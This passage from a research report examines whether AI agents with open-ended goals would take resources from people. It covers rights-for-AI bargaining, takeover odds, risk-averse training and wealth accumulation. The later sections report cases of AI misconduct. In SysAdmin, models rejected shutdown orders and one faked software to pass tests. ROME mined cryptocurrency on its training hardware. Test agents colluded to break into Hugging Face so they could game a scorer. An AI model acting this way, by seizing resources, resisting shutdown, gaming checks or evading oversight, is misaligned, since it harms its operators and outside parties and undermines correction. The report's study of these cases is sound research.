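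Even if trade would make both sides richer, each would do best to attack if it expected the other to attack. The game with contracts has two equilibria, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack, so the outcome depends largely on whether each side trusts the other not to attack.

The article's payoffs show how much trust is needed. Suppose that lasting trade is worth V to the AI, and that it gets nothing if it tries to trade with people who attack at the outset. It should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below

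(V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000).

That limit is 9% if V is 5,100, 50% if V is 6,000, and 83% if V is 10,000. When trade is only slightly better than conquest, a modest suspicion is enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to yield far more than conquest, in which case it would take a stronger suspicion.

They also think that people could build trust by granting rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could take all the value of a weak AI's work, so letting it keep some would be a sacrifice that showed they meant to cooperate. A later government tempted to take the rights away would have to weigh the trade it would lose. Salib and Goldstein point out that governments rarely tax foreign companies so heavily that the companies' property and contract rights become worthless.

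This is in some tension with another of their replies. Salib and Goldstein answer the worry that the rights would be hard to withdraw by saying that humanity would probably unite to override those rights if AIs did something very frightening. That may reassure people, but an AI could reasonably wonder what would count as frightening, and whether people would blame it for something another AI had done.

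People would also need a reason to believe an AI's promises. Salib and Goldstein argue that property helps here, because an AI that owns something can lose it in court. The law could require AIs to record how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of the numerical weights that determine their behaviour. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, penalties would have to reflect how much it helped the AI escape control. All of this depends on regulators being able to detect violations by an AI at least as capable as they are.

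### What happens as machines grow stronger

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%.

By the same reasoning, peace could hold on terms much worse for people. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% of resources from a war and people can expect 8%, with the other 20% destroyed. A peaceful division might then leave people with anything from 8% to 28%. If the AI were 99% certain to win and a war would destroy only 1% of resources, people could get at most about 2% from a peaceful division. An AI with an open-ended goal would have a use for all the rest, whereas one with a satiable goal might be easier to bargain with.

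People who saw this coming might prefer to fight while the odds were still even. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the ancient historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. They argue that trade avoids the trap because it increases total resources. In the example, though, the total would have to grow fivefold for an 8% share to equal 40% of today's resources.

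Proponents of this view also reply that an AI could ignore the losses of war only if it were almost certain to win, while losing little and before people could destroy what it wanted. People could prepare for this with an off switch, even an imperfect one, or with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people were defeated. The law could also forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving themselves without human oversight.

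Granting rights could still make matters worse if an AI traded peacefully, used its wealth to become much stronger, and then attacked when people could no longer resist. Salib and Goldstein accept this possibility but think that rights would reduce the danger more often than they increased it. They argue that AIs too weak to threaten people would stay too weak even with some wealth, and that those already strong enough to win easily would be dangerous with or without rights. For AIs in between, they consider war almost certain without rights, so granting them can at worst delay it.

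The near-certainty of war comes from the payoffs they chose. Their claim about weak AIs is also partly a matter of definition, because they say an AI that needed only some extra resources to become a serious threat probably shouldn't count as weak. A government deciding whether to grant rights would have to know in advance which kind of AI it had.

Preventing war would not settle who gets the scarce resources. In Korinek's example, people die out without any violence once machines own all the land, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal would let machines buy land. If a resident of the smelter's town sold a house to pay for food, the sale would be voluntary, but the resident would have nothing left to sell the following year.

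### Who could change the rules

Contracts protect the weaker side only while someone enforces them against the stronger side. Salib and Goldstein recognise that neither people nor AIs can credibly promise not to capture the courts. They rely instead on the stronger side gaining more from trade than from confiscation.

Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, many of whom disappeared. Foreign merchants could not recover debts from people in the Inquisition's prisons, so they became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. Salib and Goldstein use this example to show why traders need legal protection from violence, but it also shows that a powerful institution may destroy trade that benefits its own country. The Inquisition used the assets to pursue more victims, while the rest of Portugal bore much of the cost.

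Salib and Goldstein argue that changing the law would change what people do, because judges, police officers and company managers within a country generally follow the law. Judges, for example, are unlikely to enforce an AI's contracts until legislators tell them to, even if enforcing them would be sensible. Salib and Goldstein are responding to some scholars of international relations, who argue that law has little effect on powerful parties because states obey it only when it suits them.

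That answer is much more convincing while people staff the courts and the police. In a fully automated economy, machines could do this work too, and people would keep their land and power stations only if those machines continued to enforce human claims against other machines. The machines might need property rules among themselves, but those rules would not have to include people.

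## How open-ended demands would differ from those of human owners

A machine that could fight people for resources might accept a share instead. The share it would demand depends on how much it gains from each additional unit and on its attitude to risk. Over decades, its demands would also depend on how much of its income it saved. People differ from one another in these respects, but machines could differ from people much more.

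### The price of peace

Suppose an agent can enter a contest with even odds of winning 100 units of energy or getting nothing. Economists use a utility curve to work out what the agent would accept to stay out. The curve assigns each amount of resources a number representing how much the agent values it. The agent will accept any guaranteed amount whose utility is at least the average of the utilities of winning and losing.

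Consider an agent that has an even chance of winning 100 units of resources in a contest and gets nothing if it loses. If its utility is linear, 100 units are worth twice as much as 50, so it settles for 50. If its utility is the square root of resources, winning is worth 10 and the contest is worth 5 on average, so it settles for 25 units, which have a utility of 5. If its utility is linear up to 20 units and flat beyond, winning 100 units is worth no more than having 20, so it settles for 10.

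The smelter's machines are close to the linear case, since each extra megawatt-hour makes about as much metal as the one before. A household benefits less from each extra unit of energy, because heating the first room matters much more than heating the fifth. The square-root agent also benefits less from each extra unit, but its goal is still open-ended because it always prefers more. We therefore can't work out what it would cost to buy an agent off just from knowing that its goal is open-ended.

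The price also changes with the agent's chance of winning.

| Chance of winning 100 units | Linear | Square root | Linear to 20, then flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 18 |

Only the capped agent would settle for little when it is likely to win, and the amount it would accept doesn't rise with the stakes. With an even chance of winning 1,000 units, the linear agent would settle for 500, the square-root agent for 250 and the capped agent still for only 10.

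An agent's existing wealth also affects how much it would accept to stay out of the original contest. A square-root agent that already has 300 units, and will keep them whatever happens, would want about 48 units, because its utility curve is nearly straight at that level. A capped agent that already has 20 units would stay out for nothing.

The bargain also depends on people's own utility curves. If people with square-root utility and a machine with linear utility each have an even chance of winning all 100 units, the people would accept as little as 25 units rather than take that chance, and the machine no less than 50. The machine can therefore hold out for as much as 75. If the machine had no use for more than 20 units, people could keep at least 80.

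### Training machines to be cautious

Developers might be able to choose the curve. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay from Forethought, proposes training AIs to act roughly as if their utility were

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility on this curve always rises but never reaches 1, and the first few hundred dollars provide nearly all of it.

Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise if it cooperates. If its utility were linear, it would cooperate only if promised about 98% of the universe. With the proposed curve, it would cooperate for about $394. That sum has a utility of 0.98, so a 51% chance of it is worth slightly more than a 50% chance of everything. If the AI discounts the future by 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Unlike the square-root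 agent, it does not take more risks as it gets richer.

Deals remain possible across a wide range of caution. If the coefficient in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would want $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for superintelligent work, according to the essay. Too much caution is also a problem, because an extremely risk-averse AI might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving $394.

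The proposal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than victory. If it put the chance of payment at 49% and the chance of victory at 50%, no offer would be large enough. *Risk-Averse AIs* concedes that extremely powerful AIs may rate their chances of winning that highly, and proposes making deals with weaker ones first.

According to the essay, a machine can be cautious with its own money and still bold with its employer's, so owners need not worry that it would pass up profitable risks. Hedge funds already structure traders' pay so that people who are careful with their own savings take risks with the fund's money.

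Many current models seem closer to the linear case. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which is exactly risk-neutral on their scale. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Greater capability therefore doesn't necessarily make a model risk-neutral.

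These results are weak evidence of what the models would do with resources of their own. A model may calculate the expected value only because the question looks like an arithmetic problem. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent. They also tested only even odds, whereas a takeover attempt might offer a tiny chance of an enormous gain.

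Training has the same difficulty, because developers can afford to offer only small prizes and can't safely test a real opportunity to take over. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose cautiously when little was at stake. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

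*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports similar success in unfamiliar situations with models of 9 to 31 billion parameters that were trained to have particular character traits. It leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy the model's cooperation. These results are encouraging for small models, but turning down a gamble that is only described is much easier than turning down a real resource such as a power station.

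### What people and machines buy

Human owners spend much of their income on things they use up, such as food, heating and holidays. A machine with an open-ended goal would mostly buy energy, hardware and more machines, many of which would increase its income. For example, machines at a smelter might buy a furnace that serves their goal and also lets them earn more, so the same purchase can be both spending and saving.

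A company working for human shareholders would buy furnaces too, but its shareholders could later take money out to spend on themselves.

Prices may also give machines more reason to save. Korinek argues that the things people buy take more human labour to produce than the things machines buy, so the cost of what machines buy falls faster. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on savings, and over a year machines' purchases become 20% cheaper while a household's become 2% more expensive. By waiting a year, a machine could buy about 31% more and the household about 3% more. The machine would have a much stronger reason to wait, even if it were no more patient than the household. This advantage would shrink if machines spent most of their budget on land or scarce energy, or if automation made human goods cheap as well.

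### What happens when machines save more

Suppose all wealth earns a constant 5% a year. Human owners spend 3% of their wealth each year, so it grows by 2%, while machines reinvest everything. Machines that start with 1% of all wealth hold about 15% after 100 years and 77% after 200, overtaking the human owners in year 159. By year 200 the owners are 52 times as rich as at the start, though their share has fallen from 99% to 23%.

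A constant return is unrealistic over such a long period. The machines' wealth would have grown more than 17,000-fold, but the supply of land and energy for their furnaces and power stations would have grown far less, so each additional plant would usually earn less. Taxes, wars and bad investments could also interrupt the growth.

A lower return would not necessarily protect people. If the return were 1% a year and owners still spent 3% of their wealth each year, machines would hold about 17% of total wealth after a century, and the owners would have 13% of their original wealth. They could avoid this decline only by spending less.

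The mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that differences in patience would eventually divide society into rich and poor. As the economist Takashi Hayashi explains, at a constant interest rate some households' wealth grows without limit while others' falls to zero or to subsistence level. If returns fall as capital accumulates, only the most patient household avoids this decline. For example, people might save only when the return is above 3%, and machines when it is above 1%. At a return of 2%, people would run down their wealth while machines kept adding to theirs.

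Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, formalized the conjecture. In the model's steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. This result requires that households last forever, their patience never changes, and nobody can borrow against future wages. In an automated economy, wages might be too low to live on, so people who lost their capital could be much worse off than the workers in Becker's model.

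Newcomers can weaken the result. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, by Bouché and Pakhnin, finds that less patient agents can sometimes keep part of the capital when new agents keep arriving with no wealth and existing agents take no account of their welfare. Copies of a machine might be newcomers of this kind. But if the original valued a copy's success as much as its own, it could share its wealth with the copy, and the two would act like a single patient saver.

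### When patience is not enough

A patient investor can still lose everything by being wrong. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that under certain conditions, whether a trader survives in the long run depends entirely on patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Their survey *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) combines the two in an index:

survival index = log β − I.

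Here β is the weight a trader gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's, and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually loses their whole share.

Suppose a machine has a β of 0.99 and a human owner has 0.97, and each year a fair coin decides which of two investments pays. The owner knows the coin is fair. If the machine puts the chance of heads at 60%, its error almost exactly cancels its advantage in patience, and the two have the same index of about −0.030. If it puts the chance at 65%, the machine eventually loses everything to the less patient owner.

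The result that attitudes to risk don't affect survival requires complete markets, in which traders can insure against or bet on every possible event, and total resources that stay within fixed bounds. The proof also assumes that everyone's utility curve becomes infinitely steep as consumption approaches zero. The square-root curve does this, but the linear curve, the capped curve and the one in *Risk-Averse AIs* don't, so the theorem doesn't cover the machines that would be hardest to buy off.

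Blume and Easley show that in a growing economy, even without risk, agents whose utility curves bend less have an advantage because they are more willing to wait for a richer future. For example, at 2% growth, an agent with a square-root curve and a β of 0.97 outlasts one with a logarithmic curve, which bends more, and a β of 0.975. Fast growth would strengthen this effect and favour agents that are expensive to buy off.

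If markets are incomplete, even patient and well-informed traders can be driven out. Blume and Easley describe how optimists may bid up an asset so much that traders with accurate beliefs prefer to spend their money rather than save it, while the optimists save and take over the market. A machine that overestimated the return on new smelters could accumulate wealth this way because of its mistake.

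A linear agent also risks ruin. Suppose an investment triples the money staked half the time and loses it otherwise. The average gain is 50%, so the linear agent stakes everything every time, and after ten rounds it has one chance in 1,024 of having anything left. The Kelly rule, which Blume and Easley discuss, maximises long-run growth. Here it means staking a quarter of one's wealth each round, which typically gains about 6% a round.

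Copying could remove much of the danger if a thousand copies took separate gambles and pooled the results, since together they would gain close to 50% a round. If they didn't pool, all of them would eventually go broke, so it would be a mistake to count on a few lucky copies surviving. Blume and Easley warn against a similar mistake by some economists, who expected careless investors to survive as a group because a few would always be lucky.

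An agent that must stop when its resources run out may also take different risks from one that can always continue, as Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. For example, if the first agent needs 10 units to pay next month's power bill, it may prefer a small chance of getting 10 to a certainty of getting 9.

### Foundations, dynasties and companies

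People can also accumulate without limit. A charitable foundation that started with 1% of all wealth and reinvested everything would reach the same 77% after 200 years. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that the biggest earned the most. Some individual goals are open-ended too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of wanting to improve the world, which people might keep doing as long as they saw easy ways to do it.

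Companies may face pressure to accumulate even if their shareholders would rather have the money paid out. Blume and Easley's survey describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail eventually, while other firms have a chance of lasting forever. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximise profits.

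Family fortunes have often ended because an heir wasted them. If heirs lose half of a fortune every 30 years, its average growth falls from 5% a year to about 2.6%. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could make such losses less common by giving people more control over the wealth they leave, or by letting them live indefinitely.

AI agents may have less reason to be patient than their potential lifespan suggests, because developers often replace their models. An agent that expects a 30% chance each year of being replaced by a successor with different goals should discount the future by at least that much, whereas most people can expect to live for decades. It would have a reason to save for the time after its replacement only if it expected the successor to share its goals or honour its wishes.

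The accumulation example therefore shows the effect of a saving rule that people or machines could follow, though people may find it easier to abandon the rule. Trustees can decide to spend an endowment and shareholders can demand dividends, but a machine whose only goal is to acquire more metal has no reason to use its capital for anything else.

### Limited goals as a design choice

Developers could limit a machine's goal in time, scope or amount. The smelter's owners could replace the goal of making as much metal as possible with an order for 10,000 tonnes by the end of December, using only the electricity already under contract. The deadline removes the reason to buy a generator that would take five years to pay for itself. The restriction on electricity stops the machines from bidding for the town's supply, and the fixed amount leaves them little use for more power once they can fill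 the order.

An agent with a fixed target can still have some use for spare resources, as in the example of the red car. Suppose an agent needs 20 units and keeps them in a store that has a 10% chance of failing. A second, independent store would raise its chance of success from 90% to 99%, and a third would raise it to 99.9%. If taking each extra store carried a 1% risk of losing everything, the agent would take the second but not the third. Fixed targets reduce an agent's demands most when people can penalize it for taking extra resources.

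Redwood Research argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. These preferences might include receiving positive reinforcement or remaining available after a newer model replaces it. Refusing to satisfy such a preference could give the AI an unnecessary reason to work against its developers.

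Redwood Research acknowledges that AIs whose easily met preferences are satisfied might try less hard, or that more ambitious goals might come to drive their behaviour instead. Satisfying these preferences would not make AIs safe if they became vastly more powerful than people. It seems most useful when such a preference is the main reason an AI would misbehave.

Risk aversion would not necessarily stop a machine from accumulating wealth either. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that cautious AIs would avoid risky assets and so find it almost impossible to grow rich enough to take control. But a cautious machine could still reinvest at a safe 5%, and would have reason to unless it discounted the future at a higher rate. Preventing slow accumulation would therefore require another limit, such as a deadline or a maximum holding.

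If the smelter's machines stopped at 10,000 tonnes, they might leave profitable orders unfilled, so the owners would probably set a new target each year. A series of limited goals could produce as much growth as an open-ended one, but the owners could decide each year not to set another.

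## Whether present AI systems take more resources than their tasks need

An order for 10,000 tonnes of aluminium limits a smelter's demand for power only if its machines use no more than the order requires. Researchers have begun to test whether existing AI systems take more than a task needs. In two incidents, agents took computing power or access that nobody had given them.

### The SysAdmin benchmark

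Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven AI models administer a Linux computer sealed off from real systems. One task was to make remote login accept only digital keys. If a model also added a key of its own so that it could get back in later, they would count that as power-seeking, which they define as trying to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist shutdown beyond what the task needs.

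Each run consisted of ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Every model did ten runs under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. In the first condition, the models received only the basic instructions. In the second, they also received a warning that they would be shut down if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. In the third, they received a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts, and in the fourth they received both messages.

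An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, or 1.82%. The threat of shutdown had no consistent effect. The judge flagged 14 tasks under the basic instructions, 7 with the threat alone and 15 in each of the other two conditions, and numbers this small could easily differ by chance. The results varied more between models than between conditions.

| Model | Power-seeking, after correction | Resource acquisition, uncorrected score |
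|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 3.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Resource acquisition, which here includes hoarding, exploring networks and collecting data without need, averaged 0.87%. The judge could give partial scores, so this is not strictly the share of tasks in which it occurred. GPT-5 mini accounts for more than half of the total despite its low rate of power-seeking, perhaps because the judge gave it many scores too low to be flagged. The judge also put each incident in only one category, so the score for resource acquisition may be too low. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro installed software for a task it had invented, the judge counted this as modifying the environment, the most common category at 2.38%.

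### How far to trust the low rates

Two human reviewers checked all 51 tasks the judge had flagged and overturned 11 of the flags. They also checked 51 tasks chosen at random from those the judge had passed, then some more, and agreed with the judge every time. Azarm and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge was right about all 2,749 tasks it had passed. That leaves 40 real cases, or 1.4% of the 2,800 tasks.

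The assumption could leave many cases uncounted. If the judge had missed power-seeking in 1% of the tasks it passed, there would be about 27 more cases, and a random sample of 51 would have about a 60% chance of containing none of them. In a separate check, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and ignore signals to stop, and the judge, which was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge could recognise blatant power-seeking, but not that it would notice a subtle case.

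The rates also exclude refusals to stop, which Azarm and colleagues scored separately as resistance to changes of goal. During some runs, they sent a security alert, with the correct code, ordering the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Both treated the alerts as possible fakes. Claude had some grounds for suspicion, because the researchers had no way to send it system messages mid-conversation and the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages. But a refusal is a problem for owners who want a smelter to stop buying power, whatever the reason for it.

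### Longer tasks and confused models

The judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7% of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The pattern also held among attempts at the same task, so it didn't arise just because some tasks both took longer and prompted more power-seeking. It was clear in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, but several other models showed no significant link between the number of turns and power-seeking.

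Runs with misbehaviour may take more turns because models seek extra access when they are struggling with a task. But the misbehaviour itself could also add turns, since the model needs them to do work nobody asked for.

This probably helps explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate. The models had access to the names of all the tasks in the queue, and Gemini often treated the list as permission to carry on. In one run it repaired a set of scripts as instructed, then analysed some log files and wrote a report that nobody had requested, after guessing from a later task's name what that task might involve. Azarm and colleagues attribute such cases to confusion rather than strategy, and say that Gemini's rate would have been lower if they had scored them separately. Their correction instead subtracts roughly half a percentage point from each model's rate, regardless of the cause. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro,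 the average corrected rate is about 0.7%.

An AI system that misunderstands its task can still waste resources. If a system running a smelter mistook a list of possible orders for real ones, it would buy power it didn't need, and the town would pay more for electricity. The smelter's owners could fix this with clearer instructions, but that might not work on a system whose goal was to make as much metal as possible.

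Other models failed in ways that used fewer resources than doing the work properly would have. When GPT-5 mini could not build a piece of software, it made a fake version that gave the answers the tests expected. Grok 4 Fast tended to give up on difficult tasks after four or five turns. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did extra work when threatened with shutdown, going back to earlier tasks because its pass rate was 69% and it needed 70%. This was a kind of self-preservation, but its target was finite.

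### What training does to the tendency

Reinforcement learning might teach a model that avoiding shutdown or gaining access helps it earn rewards. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for this in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released versions from many points in its training. The researchers gave 16 versions the same 76 written scenarios from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental convergence, and the researchers counted the answers that scored at least 0.5.

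After the first stage, in which the model learned to imitate example answers, 25.0% of its answers counted. The rate rose to 38.2% after the model learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. In the last stage, it practised mathematics, coding and other problems whose answers a program could check. The rate reached 46.1% early in that stage but had fallen to 11.8% by the end.

The overall fall looks real, though the sample is small. Between the first version and the last, the model stopped showing the behaviour in 13 scenarios and started showing it in three. If each of those 16 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.015 in their abstract and 0.009 in their main text for the same test, but both are evidence of a fall. In a larger model from the same family,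 the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

The early peak is much less certain. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of answers at the peak, and two judges who each flagged 46% of answers at random would agree on about half. The judges agreed on 88% of answers from the final version, but two judges who each flagged 12% at random would agree on 79%. Average agreement across all versions was 69%. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words. If later versions reasoned at greater length before settling on a plan, the judge may have seen less of their plans.

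InstrumentalEval has six groups of scenarios: evading shutdown, hacking, making copies, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. None measures resource acquisition directly, though hacking and copying could each bring a model more computing power. Models describe what they would do in the scenarios, and the wording of some invites a sinister answer. For example, one has a model organising a climate conference describe steps "that humans may not immediately notice". The answers may therefore overstate or understate how readily a model would carry out such plans.

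Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code gives a model little direct reason to gather resources. This seems plausible, because a correct answer earns full marks and more electricity would not raise the score. The training rewards what this report calls a satiable goal. Rewarding a model for profit, with no upper limit, might give it more reason to gather resources.

### Mining on the training hardware

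*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, an open-source AI agent, describes a more direct case of an AI system diverting resources. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected suspicious traffic from ROME's servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The developers at first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred, and their times matched episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The developers found in the logs that the agent had started these actions itself.

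The AI agent ROME used some of the graphics processors provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It did this without being prompted to, and its tasks didn't require it. The mining took computing power away from training and raised the developers' costs.

The developers, who examined ROME's logs, call such behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. They don't claim to know of a motive, so saying that ROME wanted money goes beyond their account. Reinforcement learning can produce irrelevant behaviour without any such aim. In its simplest form, it makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, including actions that didn't contribute to the success.

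If ROME had kept the coins and spent them on more computing time, that would be much stronger evidence of an open-ended goal. The developers don't report that it did, or say how much computing power it used. They also found no clear pattern in when the alerts occurred, which makes it harder to argue that the agent was reliably working towards any goal.

The ROME case shows that an agent can take a valuable resource without its operators' consent, much like the computer virus in Korinek's example. Miners in upstate New York used electricity because people wanted the coins, but it isn't clear that anyone wanted the coins mined on ROME's servers. ROME's developers responded by creating training examples in which an agent faces similar opportunities and takes the safe course.

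### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent a task from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant them to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems.

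Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the software that marks the test. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents joined it to find solutions to particular tasks or obtain shared infrastructure or credentials.

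The agents probably didn't need any of this. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks properly, and Wijk and colleagues believe OpenAI's scoring would have accepted these answers. But the agents thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they carried on for days. Something similar follows from the red-car argument, since an agent that can't be sure it has succeeded always has a reason to do more. Here, uncertainty about whether they had met a limited goal was enough to lead the agents to seriously harm an outside company.

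There were also signs that the goal was limited. One agent had organised much of the research into cheating, though it was not a main coordinator of the attack. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems would give it control over the programs in the test. When other agents found no connection between the two, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its record ended soon afterwards. An agent that valued computing power for its own sake would still have had a reason to continue the attack.

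Several agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Another gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget, so that the newcomer could continue the work. The individual agents don't seem to have been trying to gain as much as possible for themselves, though as a group they were still trying to expand their access.

An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that the agents didn't copy themselves to other computers or try to get replacement computing power, as they might have done to survive a shutdown. The author therefore considers them rogue but not self-sovereign, because they still depended on OpenAI's hardware. This is the author's interpretation, not a finding of the inquiry. The agents did use a cloud computer that someone else had rented, mainly because it gave them easier access to the internet. One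 agent also came across credentials for a cloud-computing service and decided it was free to see what they gave access to. So the agents had some interest in other people's computing resources, but apparently as a means of cheating on the test.

The inquiry mostly covers 7 to 13 July, and agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that. The investigators had about 1,300 records, most extremely long, and relied on AI agents to analyse them, although they often found those agents unreliable. Their account of the main motive is probably the best available, but they can't rule out other motives in some agents or at later dates.

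### What short tasks can show about long-running agents

SysAdmin found power-seeking in one or two tasks in a hundred, while more than 90% of the agents active on the Hugging Face attackers' message board joined the attack. These figures measure different things. Most of the attackers were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model that the company called "highly-persistent". They had impossible tasks and could help each other. About 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than the GPT-5.2 in SysAdmin. We can't tell how much of the difference is due to newer models and how much to the circumstances, but a low rate on routine tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

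Short tasks also give an agent little reason to invest in resources. For example, an agent might need 40 turns to get access to a second computer, which would then halve the number of turns needed for all later work. For ten tasks that need five turns each, getting the second computer would raise the total from 50 turns to 65. For a job that needs 10,000 turns, it would cut the total to 5,040. The same agent, with the same goal, should therefore get the second computer only for the longer job.

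Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may be too short for instrumental convergence to appear, and recommend tests that last days or weeks. Some of the Hugging Face attackers ran for days, and they did invest in their capabilities by building shared tools and improving their internet access.

Even a machine with a 1.4% chance of seeking power on each task would have about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 50 tasks. The effect on an economy depends more on whether the machine uses the resources it takes to acquire more. Machines that increased their electricity use by 1% every month would be using 3.3 times as much after ten years as at the start, while machines that always used 1% more than they needed would still be using only 1% more.

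The argument from open-ended goals predicts this second pattern, in which an agent keeps taking more resources as long as more would help. SysAdmin and InstrumentalEval don't test this prediction because their tasks are finite. An agent told to secure a login, for example, gains nothing from resources beyond those the task requires. ROME's developers report no growth in its mining, and the Hugging Face attackers expanded their access quickly but for a finite goal.

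A better test would give identical agents different goals, such as filling one order or making as much metal as possible, and offer them the same chances to buy or take extra power. It would need to run long enough for investments to pay off and to include other users who lose when the agents take more. Simulated societies, in which agents share limited resources over many rounds, meet some of these conditions.

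## How groups of AI agents behave when resources are scarce

Researchers have put groups of AI agents in simulated societies where energy, work or customers are limited, so an agent that takes more than it needs leaves less for the others. The agents shared resources in some of these simulations and cheated or killed one another in others. The designers' instructions and rules explain part of the difference.

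### Agents that must earn their energy

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, ran 24 small worlds for up to 25 days each. Each world had six identical agents, based on a GPT model in half the worlds and a DeepSeek model in the other half. Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day, plus 0.08 units every time it called its language model, and dropped out for good when its energy reached zero. New energy came only from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could send messages, give each other energy and vote for a leader.

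In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, each agent called its model about 23 times a day, which used nearly 5 units. At that rate, an agent would have lasted about eight days without income. The three puzzles together were worth 70 units a day, more than twice what six agents used. But the agents solved only 62 puzzles across all 12 worlds, and their total earnings of 944 units imply that nearly all were the easiest kind. The average agent lasted 11 days. In Korinek's terms, most agents never produced enough to cover their upkeep. The scarcity therefore came largely from the agents' lack of skill, and better models might easily cover their upkeep in the same world.

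The agents did help each other, making 86 transfers of energy that averaged 1.6 units. Of these, 34 went to agents that did not have enough energy for the next daily charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient survived it. Some transfers were loans, which the borrower returned within a day. Agents in two of the 12 worlds transferred nothing.

Zhang and Shang also ran one extra world with no paid work. Its agents still had energy balances, daily charges and elections, and their leader could choose packs of resources from a renewable public supply. The agents sent 83 messages, and the leader chose the largest pack seven times out of eight, but no agent gave energy to another. Zhang and Shang conclude that in this world, having balances and a way to transfer them was not enough to start an exchange. This is weak evidence because there was only one such world, and all six agents dropped out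 when they reached a separate limit on model calls, while they still had energy. More energy probably would not have kept them going, so they had little reason to ask for it.

### A leader with power over work

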